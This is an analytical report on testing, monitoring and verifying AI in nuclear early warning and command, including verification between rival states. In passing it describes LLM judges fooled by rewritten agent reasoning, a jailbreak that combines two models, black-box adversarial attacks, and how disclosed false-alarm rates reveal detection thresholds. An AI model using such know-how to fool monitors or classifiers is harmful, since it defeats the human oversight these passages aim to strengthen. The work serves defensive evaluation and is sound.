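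Numerical inputs make a proof possible, but proving that software recognises an attack also requires a definition of an attack, which the inputs do not supply. Narrower requirements are more promising. Engineers might prove that the software never reports an attack when every sensor reports zero missiles, or that one faulty sensor can't trigger an alarm by itself. The false alarm of June 1980 violated the first requirement, but a faulty chip caused it, so a proof about the software alone would not have prevented it.

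Fishberg's second argument against guarantees for language models is based on a theorem about bias. An imperfect classifier can't have equal error measures for two groups if what it looks for is more common in one of them. The earlier alarm calculations show the same effect, since an alarm was more likely to be real when attacks were more common. But the theorem also applies to Level 1 classifiers. The stronger reason to doubt guarantees for language models is that nobody has a precise requirement for a fair summary of a crisis.

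### Running the new system silently

Engineers can run new software beside the old without anyone acting on the new software's output. This lets them count days without a false alarm and, because both systems receive the same live data, study the cases where the two disagree.

Suppose the sensors record 10,000 events in a year and the systems disagree about 40, few enough for analysts to examine closely. If the new system was right about 35 of them, it is probably better at dismissing harmless events. This is good evidence because it comes from real sensors, weather and faults.

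But all 10,000 events were harmless, so a program that never reported an attack would have been right every time. Engineers can test for this by adding simulated launches to a copy of the live data, using separate computers to avoid repeating the false alarm of November 1979. The result then depends partly on the simulator.

A silent trial is most useful if it includes a period of tension, when military activity is less familiar. But an officer who learned during such a period that the unapproved system was reporting an attack might find that report very hard to ignore. A government would need to decide before the trial who can see the new system's output, and when.

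### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor is a separate program that runs while a system is in use and checks whether each input resembles the training data. If the plumes in that data have an average brightness of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, a reading of 80 is six standard deviations away and should trigger a warning. More advanced monitors also check for odd combinations, such as a bright plume that climbs unusually slowly. A monitor can also check a proof's assumptions. In the tiny network, it could warn the crew when sensor error rises above 0.1 and the guarantee no longer applies.

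Monitors also make mistakes. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes models trained to estimate how typical an image was of a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than the photographs themselves.

A large nuclear attack would be unfamiliar to the software, so a good monitor might well flag the event that the warning system exists to detect. Most other uses don't have this difficulty. Software that discarded flagged inputs could miss the attack, but if it treated them all as possible attacks, every new type of rocket could cause a false alarm.

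When a monitor gives a warning, the safest response is probably to withdraw the classifier's score and show the crew the sensor data and the older system's output. This uses some of the few minutes available, and crews would have to practise working without the score, so the monitor's usefulness depends on how well this procedure works.

### Putting the evidence together

An assurance case is a structured argument that links claims about a system's safety to the evidence for them. For a warning classifier, one claim might be that it gives false alarms on fewer than one in 1,000 familiar peacetime launches, and the evidence might be 3,000 recorded launches without a false alarm. The argument must also include reasons to believe that those recordings resemble future launches and that the software in service is the version the engineers tested.

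A second claim might be that the classifier detects a mass attack from submarines. Engineers could support it with a million simulated attacks and a proof of stability, but the argument would still depend on the simulated enemy resembling the real one. An assurance case makes this weakness easy to find. It also lets an official accept the first claim and reject the second, which a single overall test score does not allow.

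In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) use the same three elements: claims, evidence and argument. They warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument give only the appearance of assurance. They think the testing of AI agents currently fails in the argument.

### Why agents are harder to test

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply. An agent combines such a model with tools, memory and a program that lets it take many steps towards a goal. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of War launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options, and promised "rigorous testing". The announcement concerns battle management and targeting, so it is not evidence of agents in NC3. However,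 Shanahan's earlier point about conventional systems feeding into nuclear decisions applies to it.

Richard and colleagues asked what such a promise could mean in practice. They screened 26 documents, mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, extracted 240 testing practices, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then identified the assumptions these practices make about the system under test, and found eight that agents weaken.

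| What testers usually assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | An agent can combine its tools into new plans, and two similar actions can have very different results |
| They know the inputs in advance | An agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and databases stay the same | An agent can gain tools or helper agents after approval |
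| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | A small early difference can alter every later step |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Stored memories can change behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The goal stays the same | An agent may reorder its priorities as events unfold |
| Parts behave in combination as they did alone | Each agent receives text that another agent has just written |
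| An operator can understand the system and step in | Agents can act quickly and change in ways that are hard to follow |

If an agent takes 20 steps and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82 per cent. Real steps are not independent, because each one starts from the result of the last, so this figure may be far off.

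Memory causes a subtler problem. In a hypothetical scenario from Richard and colleagues, an agent tracks ships and aircraft across officers' shifts. It stores its own guesses along with the sensor reports, and the next officer can't tell them apart. In nuclear warning, the next shift could likewise mistake a guess about a submarine's position for fact.

Test results for individual agents may also not hold when the agents are combined. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers obtained unsafe output less than 3 per cent of the time from either of two models alone, but 43 per cent of the time by using both. The experiment was a deliberate attack, not a test of a command system, but it shows why testers have to examine the combination.

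Most of the 240 practices in the review predate agents, and Richard and colleagues relied on reasoning rather than tests to judge how agents would undermine them. Secret programmes may already have better methods than those in the review. The review covers military command in general and does not look at NC3 separately.

### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support claims that an agent system as a whole is reliable. They identify four narrower kinds of claim that testers could support if the methods mature. Many of those methods come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command.

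Testers can limit their claim to a bounded mission by stating the role and conditions for which they trust the agent and testing only within those limits. In nuclear decision support, the role might be sorting incoming messages by subject in peacetime. Approval for that role would not extend to judging an enemy's intentions in a crisis.

Testers can also judge every step the agent took, not just its final answer. A correct summary is weak evidence of reliability if the agent ignored half the messages to produce it. Checking each step by hand is slow, so developers often use another language model as a judge, but these judges are easily misled. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent.

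The closest match to formal verification is a separate program that checks each action the agent proposes against fixed rules and blocks any action that breaks one. Engineers could prove that this checker never lets an agent write to the live warning display or send a message to nuclear forces, without having to prove anything about the language model itself. But the checker can't judge whether a permitted summary is misleading, and misleading summaries are the greater danger in decision support.

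Finally, testers can measure how much an agent's results vary between runs with the same starting point. This also matters for comparisons, because Richard and colleagues report that the effects claimed for seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

Some of the evidence can come only from use. Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and giving it samples of the live inputs, so engineers can see how far the working system has drifted. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour could miss slow drift, so it needs a fixed reference. They also want test evidence to have an expiry date, and they want a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. An official who approves an agent would then have to renew the approval regularly, even if nobody had changed the software.

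### Testing the operator with the system

Governments often answer doubts about AI by promising that a human will check its output. Whether that helps depends on how often the human notices mistakes. Suppose software gives wrong advice once in 100 cases and an operator catches nine in ten of those mistakes. One wrong decision gets through in every 1,000 cases. If more accurate software is wrong only once in 200 cases, but operators trust it more and catch only four mistakes in ten, three wrong decisions get through in every 1,000 cases, more than with the less accurate software.

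Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much, and experiments have found large effects. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flying task. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the events that mattered. Students with a usually reliable aid responded correctly only 59 per cent of the time when it failed to mention an event, and they followed its wrong instructions about 65 per cent of the time, although other instruments showed that these were wrong.

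Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

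People can also trust a machine too little or take too long to decide. In a 2024 war game about Taiwan at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, players delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that people with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to it, while those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much. A test with AI specialists could therefore give the wrong impression of how a duty crew would behave.

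None of these experiments measures how nuclear officers would react. An officer who knows that a mistake could start a war may be more sceptical than a student in a simulator. But about a third of the suggestions in the main part of the mammography study were wrong, whereas an officer might see thousands of correct results before the first wrong one. Richard and colleagues cite research in which people pay less attention as automation becomes more reliable, so the experiments could understate the problem.

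A useful test would put trained crews through the same events with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice, giving them only as much time as they would really have. Testers should record when crews reject the advice and why, because approvals can rise either when the system improves or when crews start approving its advice out of habit.

Fishberg hopes that where proof is impossible, systems that explain their output will let operators catch errors. But Richard and colleagues review research showing that explanations sometimes increase over-reliance by making wrong advice look more plausible, so developers would also have to test the explanations on operators. Richard and colleagues did not assess methods for testing supervision, and they call this the largest gap. There is currently less evidence to support a promise of human control than a promise of testing.

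### AI and what commanders believe

Even a well-tested crew and warning system may receive information that AI has already shaped. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) argues that the most serious risks may come from AI speeding up decisions, acting on people's behalf and "shaping what commanders believe to be true", rather than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons. He expects the most advanced models to increase automation bias, and warns of "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious. The term suggests that a commander no longer has any independent way to judge the information AI provides about events.

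Suppose an AI intelligence summary wrongly persuades a commander that serious tension has become a crisis. Based on the earlier table of alarms, the commander would then think an alarm had a 78 per cent chance of being real, when the correct figure was 27 per cent. The commander would treat a probable false alarm as a probable attack, even though the warning software had worked as its testers expected.

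Shanahan's argument is a warning based on experience, not an experimental result, but testers could examine part of it. They could give several crews the same alarm after different AI-written briefings and compare their decisions, or hide an error in a briefing and see whether anyone traces it to its source. Such exercises would still leave out much of a real crisis. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that no existing simulation can capture all of nuclear command in those conditions, and that exercises and war games are crucial but insufficient.

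## What could a state disclose without exposing its capabilities?

Test material ranges from definitions of terms, which a state can publish at almost no risk, to the trained model, which a rival could use to refine an attack until the model failed to detect it. Documents released by the United States show how much one nuclear-armed state is willing to disclose.

### What the United States already publishes

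The Department of Defense cleared its 2025 guidebook on testing AI for unlimited public release. The guidebook explains how test teams should examine training data, models and the systems that contain them. According to its summary, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change a model's output. A rival that read the guidebook would learn how American testers should work, but not what they have found.

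Some of the rules for testing nuclear weapons are public too. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023) is a 120-page instruction with no release restrictions. The command's shorter instruction on targeting software for the same missiles also has none. It names the Air Force's safety design rules for nuclear weapon systems and its nuclear certification programme, so a rival can at least find out which rules apply.

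U.S. Strategic Command's 2020 instruction on testing nuclear weapons is more informative, because officials blacked out the parts they considered sensitive and released the rest. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, by the institute's director, Peter Hayes (2026), shows that a reader can still see how the command defines a weapon's reliability, who approves the method for calculating it and what each test report must contain. Officials removed most of the numbers, including how many tests the command requires and how confident it wants to be in the results. The instruction requires enough tests each year to detect "a given amount" of decline in reliability, but a reader can't tell what amount.

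The instruction also requires the service responsible for the weapon to apply for a waiver when there are too few tests. The service must state the risk, the smallest decline it could still detect, and what it will do to reduce the risk. A similar rule would suit warning software, which will always have too few tests of a large attack. A state could publish the rule without publishing any of the waivers.

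Officials did leave one test standard visible, for a radio link between airborne command posts and missile launch sites. A connection rate of 99 per cent is fully satisfactory, and anything below 96 per cent is unacceptable. A rival can learn from this what the military requires of the link, but not how well the link works.

Most of U.S. Strategic Command's *Guidelines for Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing and Reporting* (2025) is still classified, according to Nautilus's listing, but the released part explains the test process quite well.

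*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) quotes definitions of several errors from a second instruction, issued in 2011, on missile warning itself. A false report is a report of a missile event that did not happen or did not meet the reporting criteria. A mission failure is an operator's failure to report a real event that met the criteria. Mistyping is reporting an event as the wrong kind. The instruction also states that the balance between detection and mistaken reports can be adjusted, but that the rate of mistaken reports cannot be reduced to zero. The trade-off between false alarms and missed detections is therefore public, but officials blacked out the ten measures they use to judge how well regional missile warning works.

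These two instructions are imperfect precedents. The command released them because a researcher requested them under the law, so they show that the United States can tolerate this kind of disclosure, but not that it would volunteer it. The warning instruction may also be out of date, and neither was written with machine learning in mind.

### From safest to most revealing

The US Department of Defense's manual for deciding what to keep secret, *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), lists information that could reveal a capability or a weakness. The list covers performance details such as sensitivity, resolution, reaction time, thresholds and failure rates, and testing details such as plans, schedules, objectives, raw output and results. Officials must judge what damage disclosing an item would do before they classify it, so nothing on the list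 is automatically secret.

When officials classify an item, they write down why it is valuable, what damage its disclosure would cause and how people can discuss the subject without revealing it. The table below applies much the same approach to an exchange between rivals, except that it lists each item's value to the recipient. Its rows run from the safest material to the most revealing.

| Material | Value to the recipient | What it betrays | Safer substitute |
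|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Both sides mean the same thing by "false alarm" | Almost nothing | None needed |
| Who tests, and who may refuse approval | Shows whether testers are independent of developers | Offices that a spy might target | Job titles without names or places |
| Documentation standards | Shows what the state records about each test | Which records exist to steal | Blank forms |
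| Criteria for rigour and severity | Shows which errors the state takes most seriously | Which systems get the lightest testing | The criteria applied to an invented system |
| Definitions of metrics | Prevents misreading of any later figures | What developers are trying to improve | Textbook definitions with made-up data |
| Types of failure | Warns of faults the recipient may share | Weaknesses that engineers have not fixed | A general list that does not say which faults occurred |
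| Incident summaries | Gives lessons from real events | What the sensors detected, and when | The decade, the broad cause and the remedy |
| Simulators built on public physics | Gives both sides a common test | Which physical effects the state thinks matter | A university's simulator |
| Real scores | Gives evidence of actual performance | The limits of the sensors | A loose bound, or scores on public data |
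| Thresholds | Shows how the state balances the two kinds of error | How weak a signal must be to escape | The name of the office that sets the threshold |
| Test cases | Shows exactly what the state tested | What it did not test | Broad categories that both sides agree on |
| Threat models | Could expose mistakes about the recipient's own missiles | What the state's intelligence agencies know | An invented missile |
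| The trained model | Lets the recipient run its own tests | Nearly everything, including how to fool it | A demonstration model trained on public data |

The order is a judgement, and an item's place in it can change greatly with how specific the item is. Listing "sensor failure" as a type of failure is harmless, but disclosing that a system "misses launches when the sun is low over the northern sea" is more dangerous than disclosing many test scores.

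States could start with vocabulary, as Chinese and American experts already have. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gives the American definitions, and Chinese experts wrote a counterpart. The American glossary, last extended in January 2026, defines machine learning, meaningful human control and strategic stability, but has no entry for TEVV or false alarms. Many other terms still need defining, since according to Hayes, rivals and the American public don't know many of the terms in the American warning instruction.

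A state could publish criteria that set how rigorously it tests warning software according to how severe a failure would be. The recipient would then know, for example, whether the state requires a full retest after engineers retrain a classifier that could cause a false alarm. Civil aviation has used public criteria of this kind for decades. Its main software standard, DO-178C, sorts programs into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have and requires more checks at the higher levels.

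The experts behind the 2024 white paper produced the closest thing to an agreed list of what to release. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* asks states to consider publishing these documents where national security allows:

- documentation standards, policy and doctrine for designing military AI
- criteria for how rigorously to test safety-critical components, and how to reduce their risks
- criteria for judging how severe an accident could be
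- standards and procedures for legal reviews
- processes for including AI in assessments of the risk from a whole system, or from several connected systems

Every item on this list is a rule or procedure rather than a test result, and most correspond to the first few rows of the table. The experts were evidently cautious. They could also have included metric definitions and general lists of failure types at low risk, since these are not much more sensitive than severity criteria.

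### How test material leaks

Two fictional states, Ostria and Velmark, illustrate how disclosures can leak information about a state's capabilities. Each has nuclear missiles and uses a machine-learning classifier in its early warning system.

Suppose Ostria gives Velmark its 500 test cases. Velmark finds that 400 are attacks from silos, 100 are attacks from submarines, and none involves fewer than 20 missiles. Ostria's classifier might handle a smaller attack well, but Velmark now knows that Ostria hasn't tested it on one. A longer list might not help, because its gaps would be easier to see.

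Threat models, which describe the missiles and tactics that Ostria expects to face, reveal how much Ostria knows about Velmark's weapons. Velmark built the missiles, so it can check the models' accuracy. If the simulated plume is within 2 per cent of the true brightness, Velmark will conclude that Ostria's satellites measured a test flight very accurately or that somebody stole the design. If the plume is 40 per cent too dim, Velmark learns that Ostria doesn't know the true brightness. If the simulation includes a decoy that Velmark has never flown, Velmark will start looking for a spy. The Department of Defense's manual gives a related example, in which reporting that reveals how well decoys or deception work deserves protection.

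It would be safer for Velmark to tell Ostria the size, staging and typical flight path of its own civilian space rockets instead, much of which is public anyway. Ostria could use this to avoid mistaking a satellite launch for an attack, without revealing what it knows about Velmark's missiles.

Scores reveal most when a state breaks them down. Velmark would learn little about how to attack from an average detection rate of 95 per cent. But if the rate is 99 per cent for large liquid-fuelled rockets and 70 per cent for small solid-fuelled ones, Velmark knows which to use. Scores by weather, region or time of day would help it in the same way. But a friendly expert would want to see these breakdowns too, because an average can hide a serious weakness.

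The results of test attacks on the software are more sensitive still. *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) recommends that red teams try to fool military AI. Callahan, who works for Scale AI, a company that supplies AI to the military, describes the results as a functional "user's guide" to the AI's weaknesses. Operators are meant to use this guide to recognise untrustworthy output, but an enemy could use it to make the AI produce such output.

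Keeping a model secret may not protect it, because inputs that fool one neural network often fool another that has learned the same task. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues demonstrated this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). They sent images of handwritten digits to a company's online classifier and saw only its answers, which they used to train a substitute. They then altered other images until the substitute misclassified them. The company's classifier got 84 per cent of the altered images wrong.

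Velmark can't send test images to Ostria's warning system, and a rocket plume is much harder to alter than a digital picture, so the 84 per cent figure is no guide to how often such an attack would work. But if Ostria published the design of its network and a sample of its training data, Velmark could build a substitute and practise its attacks on it. Any demonstration model that Ostria shares should differ from the real one in both design and data.

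A state may want its rival to know that its software works. The American manual tells officials to consider whether to publicise a system's performance "as a show of force" or protect it to hide weaknesses. Evidence that Ostria reliably detects submarine launches could discourage Velmark from trying a surprise attack. But Ostria also has a reason to exaggerate, so Velmark may not believe a good score. And once Ostria has published good scores for submarine and silo launches, its silence about hypersonic missiles will look like an admission that it detects them poorly.

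### What one false alarm rate gives away

Even a single number can reveal a threshold. Suppose Ostria's software scores the brightness of every patch of an infrared image. Suppose also that when there is no missile, noise makes the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero. If scores are measured in standard deviations of the noise, a missile of strength 4 produces scores that vary in the same way around an average of 4.

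Ostria announces that each look at an empty patch has a 0.00135 chance of a false alarm. Velmark checks a table of the normal distribution and finds that noise exceeds three standard deviations with this probability, so the threshold must be 3. A missile of strength 3 has scores centred on the threshold, so the software detects it in only 50 per cent of looks. Velmark can calculate the detection rate for any other strength in the same way.

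| Strength of the missile's signal | Chance of detection in one look |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 5 | 98% |

If Velmark's engineers could reduce a missile's signal from 4 to 2, they would cut its chance of detection from 84 per cent to 16 per cent.

Now suppose that Ostria says only that the false alarm rate is below 1 in 100. Velmark can work out that the threshold is above 2.33, but it could be 2.5, 3 or 5. A missile of strength 3 might have a 75 per cent or a 2 per cent chance of detection. Velmark still learns that any missile weaker than 2.33 would escape more than half the time, but it can no longer tell how much stronger a missile could be and still do so.

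The looser figure is also less reassuring. If the software examined 1,000 empty patches a day, a rate just under 1 in 100 would mean nearly ten false detections a day. Velmark wants to know how often a false alarm reaches Ostria's commanders, and it can't tell that from the rate for a single look.

A figure for the whole system is more useful and can also be safer to disclose. Suppose Ostria states that the chance of a false alarm from a series of looks is one in a million. If one detection were enough to raise an alarm, the threshold would be about 4.75. If the software needed three detections in a row, with independent noise in each, a false-detection rate of 1 in 100 per look would be enough (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 is one in a million), and the threshold would be only 2.33. As long as Ostria keeps the number of looks secret, the disclosed figure is consistent with either threshold.

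The calculation simplifies reality. Real noise has more extreme values than a normal distribution, because of events like sunlight glinting off a cloud, and consecutive looks at the same cloud are not independent. Velmark would also need to convert standard deviations of noise into brightness before it could redesign a missile, but a second published figure could make that possible.

### Harmless facts that add up

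Suppose Ostria also announces that it detects a certain Velmark missile in 84 per cent of looks. With the threshold at 3, the missile's strength must be 4. Velmark built the missile and knows its true brightness, so it can work out that one standard deviation of Ostria's noise equals a quarter of that brightness. It can then predict how well Ostria would detect any missile, including one that Velmark has never flown, which it could not do from either figure alone.

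Unclassified facts can reveal a secret when somebody combines them. The American term for this problem is classification by compilation. According to Hayes, U.S. Strategic Command cited the similar "mosaic" theory when it withheld some unclassified parts of its weapon-testing instruction. Officials could abuse this argument to withhold almost anything, so under the Department of Defense's manual they may classify a collection only if the combination reveals something new, not merely because it is large.

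The manual also includes a question for officials about whether AI could piece a capability together from scattered data. This is a reasonable worry in 2026, when a rival can use software to read every budget document, contract and conference paper that mentions a sensor. Ostria's reviewers should therefore check a proposed exchange as a whole, along with everything already public and everything they sent in previous years. They could give the collection to a separate team and ask it to estimate the threshold. If the team's estimate is close, the collection reveals too much.

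The timing of a disclosure can also reveal information. If Ostria adds a new type of failure to its list a week after Velmark tests a missile, Velmark will guess that its missile caused the failure. Ostria can reveal just as much by answering nine questions and declining the tenth. The two states can avoid both problems fairly easily by exchanging documents on a fixed date each year and agreeing on the questions before either side begins to answer.

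Incident summaries need the most editing for this reason. If a summary gives the minute of a false alarm, Velmark can check what it was doing then. Old or aggregated data is safer. Hayes reproduces counts of American warning conferences up to the early 1980s from a 1985 Naval Postgraduate School thesis. Conferences to evaluate possible threats had increased fourfold since the late 1970s, and only six events led to a threat assessment conference. No current equivalent is public. Such counts would show a rival how often alarms pass each stage of human checking, but publishing them some years later would make them harder to connect with the present software.

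### What other nuclear-armed states publish

The United Kingdom probably comes closest to the United States in what it publishes on testing military AI. In November 2024, its Ministry of Defence released JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that assigns responsibility for AI systems and sets requirements for testing them throughout their life cycle. India launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy military AI in October 2024. Both documents cover military AI in general, so they are comparable with the American guidebook but not with the released instructions on nuclear weapons and missile warning.

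France is a member of the European Defence Agency, but the agency's white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is the product of a European working group and is not evidence of how France tests its own nuclear systems. China's position paper on military AI sets out policy rather than test procedures. The 2024 white paper does not commit the Chinese government to release any of the documents it lists.

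Russia, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have published no well-known equivalent of the American guidebook. Some of these states may have good test rules that they keep secret, so the lack of publications is weak evidence about the quality of their testing. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), surveys national views, policies and good practices on military AI. Diplomats could use such a survey to find out which documents are already available to compare.

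Wehsener and colleagues write that the American nuclear command system is the best understood because so much about it is public. A rival can already read American test guidance without offering anything in return. If the two sides negotiated an exchange of equal amounts of information, the United States might send only documents it had already published, while the rival would have to release documents for the first time. It would be fairer for both sides to answer the same questions, including some about AI in missile warning that American publications do not yet cover.

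### A sample exchange between Ostria and Velmark

Ostria and Velmark agree to exchange eight short documents on the first Monday of March each year. Officials can hand over the general rules in writing and show the more sensitive pages only at a meeting. The American manual similarly distinguishes disclosure, which is spoken or visual, from release, which is the physical transfer of documents. The other side can still remember a page it was shown, but a copy is less likely to reach a third country.

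Ostria's first package might look like this.

| Document | What Ostria sends | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "A false alarm is an alarm that reaches the duty commander when no missile attack is under way. If the software cancels an alarm earlier, it is a rejected detection." | How many detections the software rejects |
| Approval | A test office outside the missile forces must approve the software. Only the defence minister can overrule it. The office has refused approval at least once in ten years. | Names, places and the reason for the refusal |
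| Test report | A blank form with spaces for the source of the data, the share of it that is simulated, known gaps and the date the approval expires | Any completed form |
| Severity scale | Four levels. At level 4, a failure could send a false warning to the head of government. Level 4 software needs independent testers, trials with real crews and a full retest after any retraining. | The level of each real system |
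| Metrics | Formulas for false alarm and missed detection rates, with an example using invented data | Real scores and thresholds |
| Failure types | A list agreed with Velmark, including lost sensors, unfamiliar rockets and test data in live systems, and a statement that Ostria tests for all of them | The test cases, and which failures occurred |
| Past incident | "More than ten years ago, simulated data appeared on a live display. Crews identified the mistake. We have since moved all simulations to separate computers." | The date, the place and the sensors involved |
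| Bounded result | "In a silent trial lasting at least a year, the software would have sent the duty commander fewer than six false alarms a year." | The exact number, the length of the trial and the threshold |

The bounded result is deliberately loose. If Ostria had seen no false alarms in exactly one year, the 3/*n* rule would let it claim fewer than three a year with 95 per cent confidence. Ostria instead claims fewer than six, which hides whether the trial had any false alarms. Velmark can't calculate the threshold from this result because it doesn't know how many looks the software took or how many detections it needed.

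The two states could add a practical exercise like the one with public radar images, but with an invented missile and a simulator. A university in a third country would write the simulator from published physics. Nobody would learn how well the real systems work, but each side would see how the other splits its data, handles a missing sensor and explains a bad result, which is difficult to judge from a blank form.

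Velmark would get some practical benefit from Ostria's documents. It might notice that the test report has no field for whether the training and test simulators rely on the same intelligence. Ostria could add one without revealing anything about the simulators. Velmark might also realise that it doesn't itself require a full retest after retraining, and decide to start requiring one.

Suppose Velmark shares a severity scale that puts a missed attack at level 4 and a false alarm at level 3. This might worry Ostria, which would have reason to suspect that Velmark accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. Ostria might then want to give earlier notice of its own missile tests. Velmark would have revealed this priority without revealing a threshold that Ostria could exploit.

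A competent official could write nearly all of the package without running any tests, and the two entries that describe real events, the incident and the silent trial, are too vague for Velmark to check. Ostria would need some other way to show that the tests took place.

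## Can a state prove that it tested without showing the system?

Velmark has three reasons to doubt Ostria's report of a silent trial with fewer than six false alarms a year. Ostria may never have run the trial, it may have misreported the result, or it may have tested one classifier and installed another in its warning centre. Cryptography and secure hardware can help a lot against a false score, but very little against a switch of software after the test.

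### Fingerprints deposited in advance

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing a single weight in a neural network gives a completely different string, and there is no publicly known practical way to make two different files that produce the same string.

Ostria could send Velmark the fingerprints of its classifier and its test plan before the test. The plan would list the kinds of launch to simulate and the pass mark. If Ostria later lowered the pass mark or swapped the classifier, the new file would not match the fingerprint Velmark already had.

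Short files need extra protection. If the only secret in a test report were the number of false alarms, Velmark could fingerprint the report with each plausible number until one result matched Ostria's fingerprint. Ostria can prevent this by adding a long random number to each file before fingerprinting it.

The two states also have to limit the number of deposits. Suppose a bad classifier has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If Ostria deposits 20 such classifiers and their results are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>) that at least one passes, and Ostria could then mention only that one.

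A fingerprint proves that a file existed by a certain date and has not changed since, but Ostria could deposit the fingerprint of a report on a test that never happened.

### Proving a score without revealing the classifier

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer can use such a proof to demonstrate that a model with secret weights reached a stated score on public test inputs.

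Ostria would rewrite its classifier in whole numbers, because the proof needs every step to be exact. It would then run the classifier on the test launches, record every intermediate number and commit to that record with a fingerprint. If Ostria did the calculation correctly, the record satisfies a very long list of equations. The proof combines these into a few equations between polynomials and checks them at random points that Ostria can't predict when it commits to the record.

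A few random points are enough because two different polynomials rarely agree. If their degree is at most 1,000, they agree at no more than 1,000 points, so the chance that they agree at a point picked at random from two billion is at most one in two million. Real systems pick from far larger sets. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the chance of a false step passing the check at about one in 10<sup>31</sup>. To keep the classifier secret, Ostria would also mask its answers with random numbers.

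The proof must show that the tested classifier is the one whose fingerprint Ostria deposited. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) does this by splitting a network into layers. Each layer's proof includes a check that the layer's weights match the published fingerprint, and the checker confirms that each layer's output is the next layer's input.

### Cost and size

Proving a calculation takes much longer than doing it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports slowdowns of 92 to 143 times for small networks. That would be far too slow for live warning, but tests don't need real-time results.

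The closest published case to a warning classifier is an image classifier with 15 million weights. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that an early system took 88.3 seconds to prove the classifier's result for one image, and a later one takes 2.2 seconds. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 requires 30,000 failure-free trials. If each trial used a single image, proving them all at 2.2 seconds each would take about 18 hours. If each trial were a simulated launch of 60 images, one machine would need about 46 days, or 46 machines would need one day. The method is not limited to one type of network. On a single server, *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) can prove the results of every model in a standard industry benchmark for small devices.

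Proofs for language models, which matter for decision support, have recently become practical too. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each reply came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs might also help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

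The table compares several systems. A token is a word or part of a word.

| System | Size of model | Reported speed or cost | Main weakness for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier proof (*Toward Web 4.0*) | 15 million weights | 2.2 seconds per image | Small model |
| NanoZK (Wang) | 124 million | About 14 minutes for one pass (projected) | Slow for its size |
| Sable (Solberg) | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents | Does not hide the weights |
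| FlashProve (Solberg) | 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens a second on one graphics chip | Checks one token per proof by default |

Sable's weakness would rule it out for a secret classifier. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely.

Another, much faster method checks only a path through the network. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to the whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof of a language model with 7 billion weights. But the method relies on weaker assumptions, and Ostria would have to reveal the weights along the path.

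### What a valid proof leaves open

Most of these proofs concern a whole-number version of the model, which can behave differently from the original. In Solberg's main test, the two versions chose the same next token only 86.3 per cent of the time. Ostria would have to put the whole-number version into service for Velmark to have a proof about the system in use.

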